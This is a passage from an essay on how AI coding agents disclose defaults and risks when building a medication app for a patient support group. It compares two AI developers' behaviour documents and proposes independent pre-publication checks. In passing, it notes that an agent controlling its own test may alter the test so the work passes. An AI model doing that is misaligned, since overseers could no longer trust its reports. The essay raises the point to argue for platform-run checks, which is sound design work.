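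Operators should still be responsible for choices that only they can make, such as deciding that the group needs a diagnosis field. There are strong practical reasons to give the companies that control the model, the harness and the hosting more of the responsibility for technical protections. At a minimum, those companies should tell the operator which legal and technical decisions remain open.

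### What the model developers' documents say

OpenAI's Model Spec, updated on 29 October 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, from January 2026, describe how each company's models should behave. Both companies want their models to look beyond the literal wording of a request, but they describe the limits differently.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. The Spec also says that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model should raise considerations the user may have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat a prediction of what the user will choose as a decision the user has already made.

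Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to respect standards the user hasn't stated. For instance, Claude should normally stick to a project's existing programming language. If it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but need not fix them. Under either document, an assistant could reasonably add a permission check to the medication app. An unexplained 12-month limit on a patient's history is harder to justify, because the operator may want something else.

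The updated Model Spec is the more explicit of the two on assumptions. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that in unclear, sensitive or costly cases the model should disclose its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently. In the Spec's example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. This guidance appears in a section on memories and other context, so applying it to defaults in generated code extends it. The reasoning also applies well there, since a retention period for health data is sensitive and easy to set without telling anyone.

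The same section distinguishes a one-off request from a lasting preference, and information the user gave from information the model inferred. Both distinctions would help with the remembered debugging habits in the earlier memory experiment.

Anthropic asks Claude to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. For long unsupervised tasks, Claude's constitution recommends avoiding unnecessary stops, for example by asking a question while continuing to work, or by making choices clear and reversible. This suits an app that stays private during development, but is less helpful if the agent publishes the app before the user answers.

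The documents also give different guidance on people outside the conversation. Anthropic wants Claude to consider the interests of people who aren't giving it instructions, and lists individual privacy among the values Claude should weigh. That gives Claude a reason to raise the patients' interests even if the operator never mentions them.

Care for the people affected is one of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). But OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously, and that the models should follow a ranking of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Mowshowitz notes that the October update moved the principle on controlling side effects from the highest level of the Spec to one that users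 can explicitly override. He consulted Claude Opus and reports that it didn't consider this a practical change.

It is unclear whether that principle covers a generated app's later effects on patients. Most of the examples in the 2025 version are actions the agent itself takes, such as sending an email or deleting a file. A deletion routine that first runs a year after the agent has finished is less obviously covered.

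Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because several considerations already support their answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. The bank-details example seems to have this problem, since almost anyone would want to be asked before money goes to a new account. An example about whether to keep access logs for 90 or 180 days would be more useful, because either period is defensible and the model would still have to decide whether to tell the user which one it chose.

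Both documents describe intended behaviour, so neither is evidence of what an assistant will do in a particular project. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Blocking publication and showing warnings

Deng and colleagues propose that an unresolved risk should trigger a structured block, so that the agent can't finish with only a warning or a code comment. They also want developers to turn common unstated requirements into rules that software can check throughout a project. Before deployment, the agent would automatically verify that secret files are excluded and initial passwords have been changed.

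A block that depends on the agent admitting to a risk would miss most of the problems. In the replay experiment, the agent had acknowledged the risk in only about a fifth of the runs where a flaw returned. Independent checks are therefore essential. The harness or hosting platform should run them, because an agent that controls its own test may change the test to make it pass. For the medication app, the rules could include:

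```text
Do not publish if:
- a visitor without a login can read a test patient's entry
- one test patient can read or change another's entries
- the project contains a secret file or an initial password
- nobody has decided who may open the app
```

The first three conditions have clear right answers. The last only ensures that the operator makes a decision, which could still be a bad one. Applying such a rule to every open setting would bring back the long questionnaire, so blocks should cover only choices that could cause serious harm as soon as the app goes live.

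Blocks can also prevent or delay legitimate work. A teacher may want to publish an insecure practice app with invented data, and a false alarm could delay an urgent repair. The platform could allow an exception for invented data and record who approved it, but an exception for real patients' data should require more than another click.

Privacy International suggests warnings, disclaimers or stop screens for people who build apps and for people who use them. Warning users is important because they bear much of the risk and never see the builder's conversation with the assistant. Patients wouldn't learn much from a general banner such as "AI helped build this app", especially if it appeared on thousands of apps. A short statement of who can read their entries and how long the app keeps them could be more useful.

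Even that warning does little to protect patients if the support group uses no other app. Publication should wait until the app passes the basic access checks, regardless of how the warning is worded.

### A disclosure for the medication app

The agent's message to the operator should start with the decisions that need attention and leave out protections that nobody needs to choose. In the example below, the app stays private while the operator decides, so the agent can finish the work without exposing patients' data. The agent doesn't mention password hashing, but it does mention the 90-day log because the operator might reasonably prefer a different period. It also states what it hasn't checked.

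```text
The medicines app is ready for you to test. Nobody else can open it yet.

DECIDE BEFORE YOU INVITE PATIENTS

1. Who may read a patient's list besides the patient?
   Now: nobody, including administrators.
   Suggestion: let each patient choose whether to add a carer.

2. How long should medicine entries stay?
   Now: until the patient deletes them.
   People with long illnesses may need the history, but a leak
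   would expose everything that is still stored.

YOU CAN CHANGE THESE LATER

- Access log: 90 days. It contains times, network addresses and
  account numbers, but no medicine names. A longer log helps you
  trace older break-ins and reveals more about patients' habits.
- Closed accounts: the app deletes the data at once. Copies stay
  in the app's backups for up to 30 days.

To change a setting, write something like
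"Keep the access log for 180 days."

Tested: a second patient could not open the first patient's list.
Not checked: how long the hosting company keeps its own copies.

If other people enter their data, you are probably responsible for
those data under data-protection law.
```
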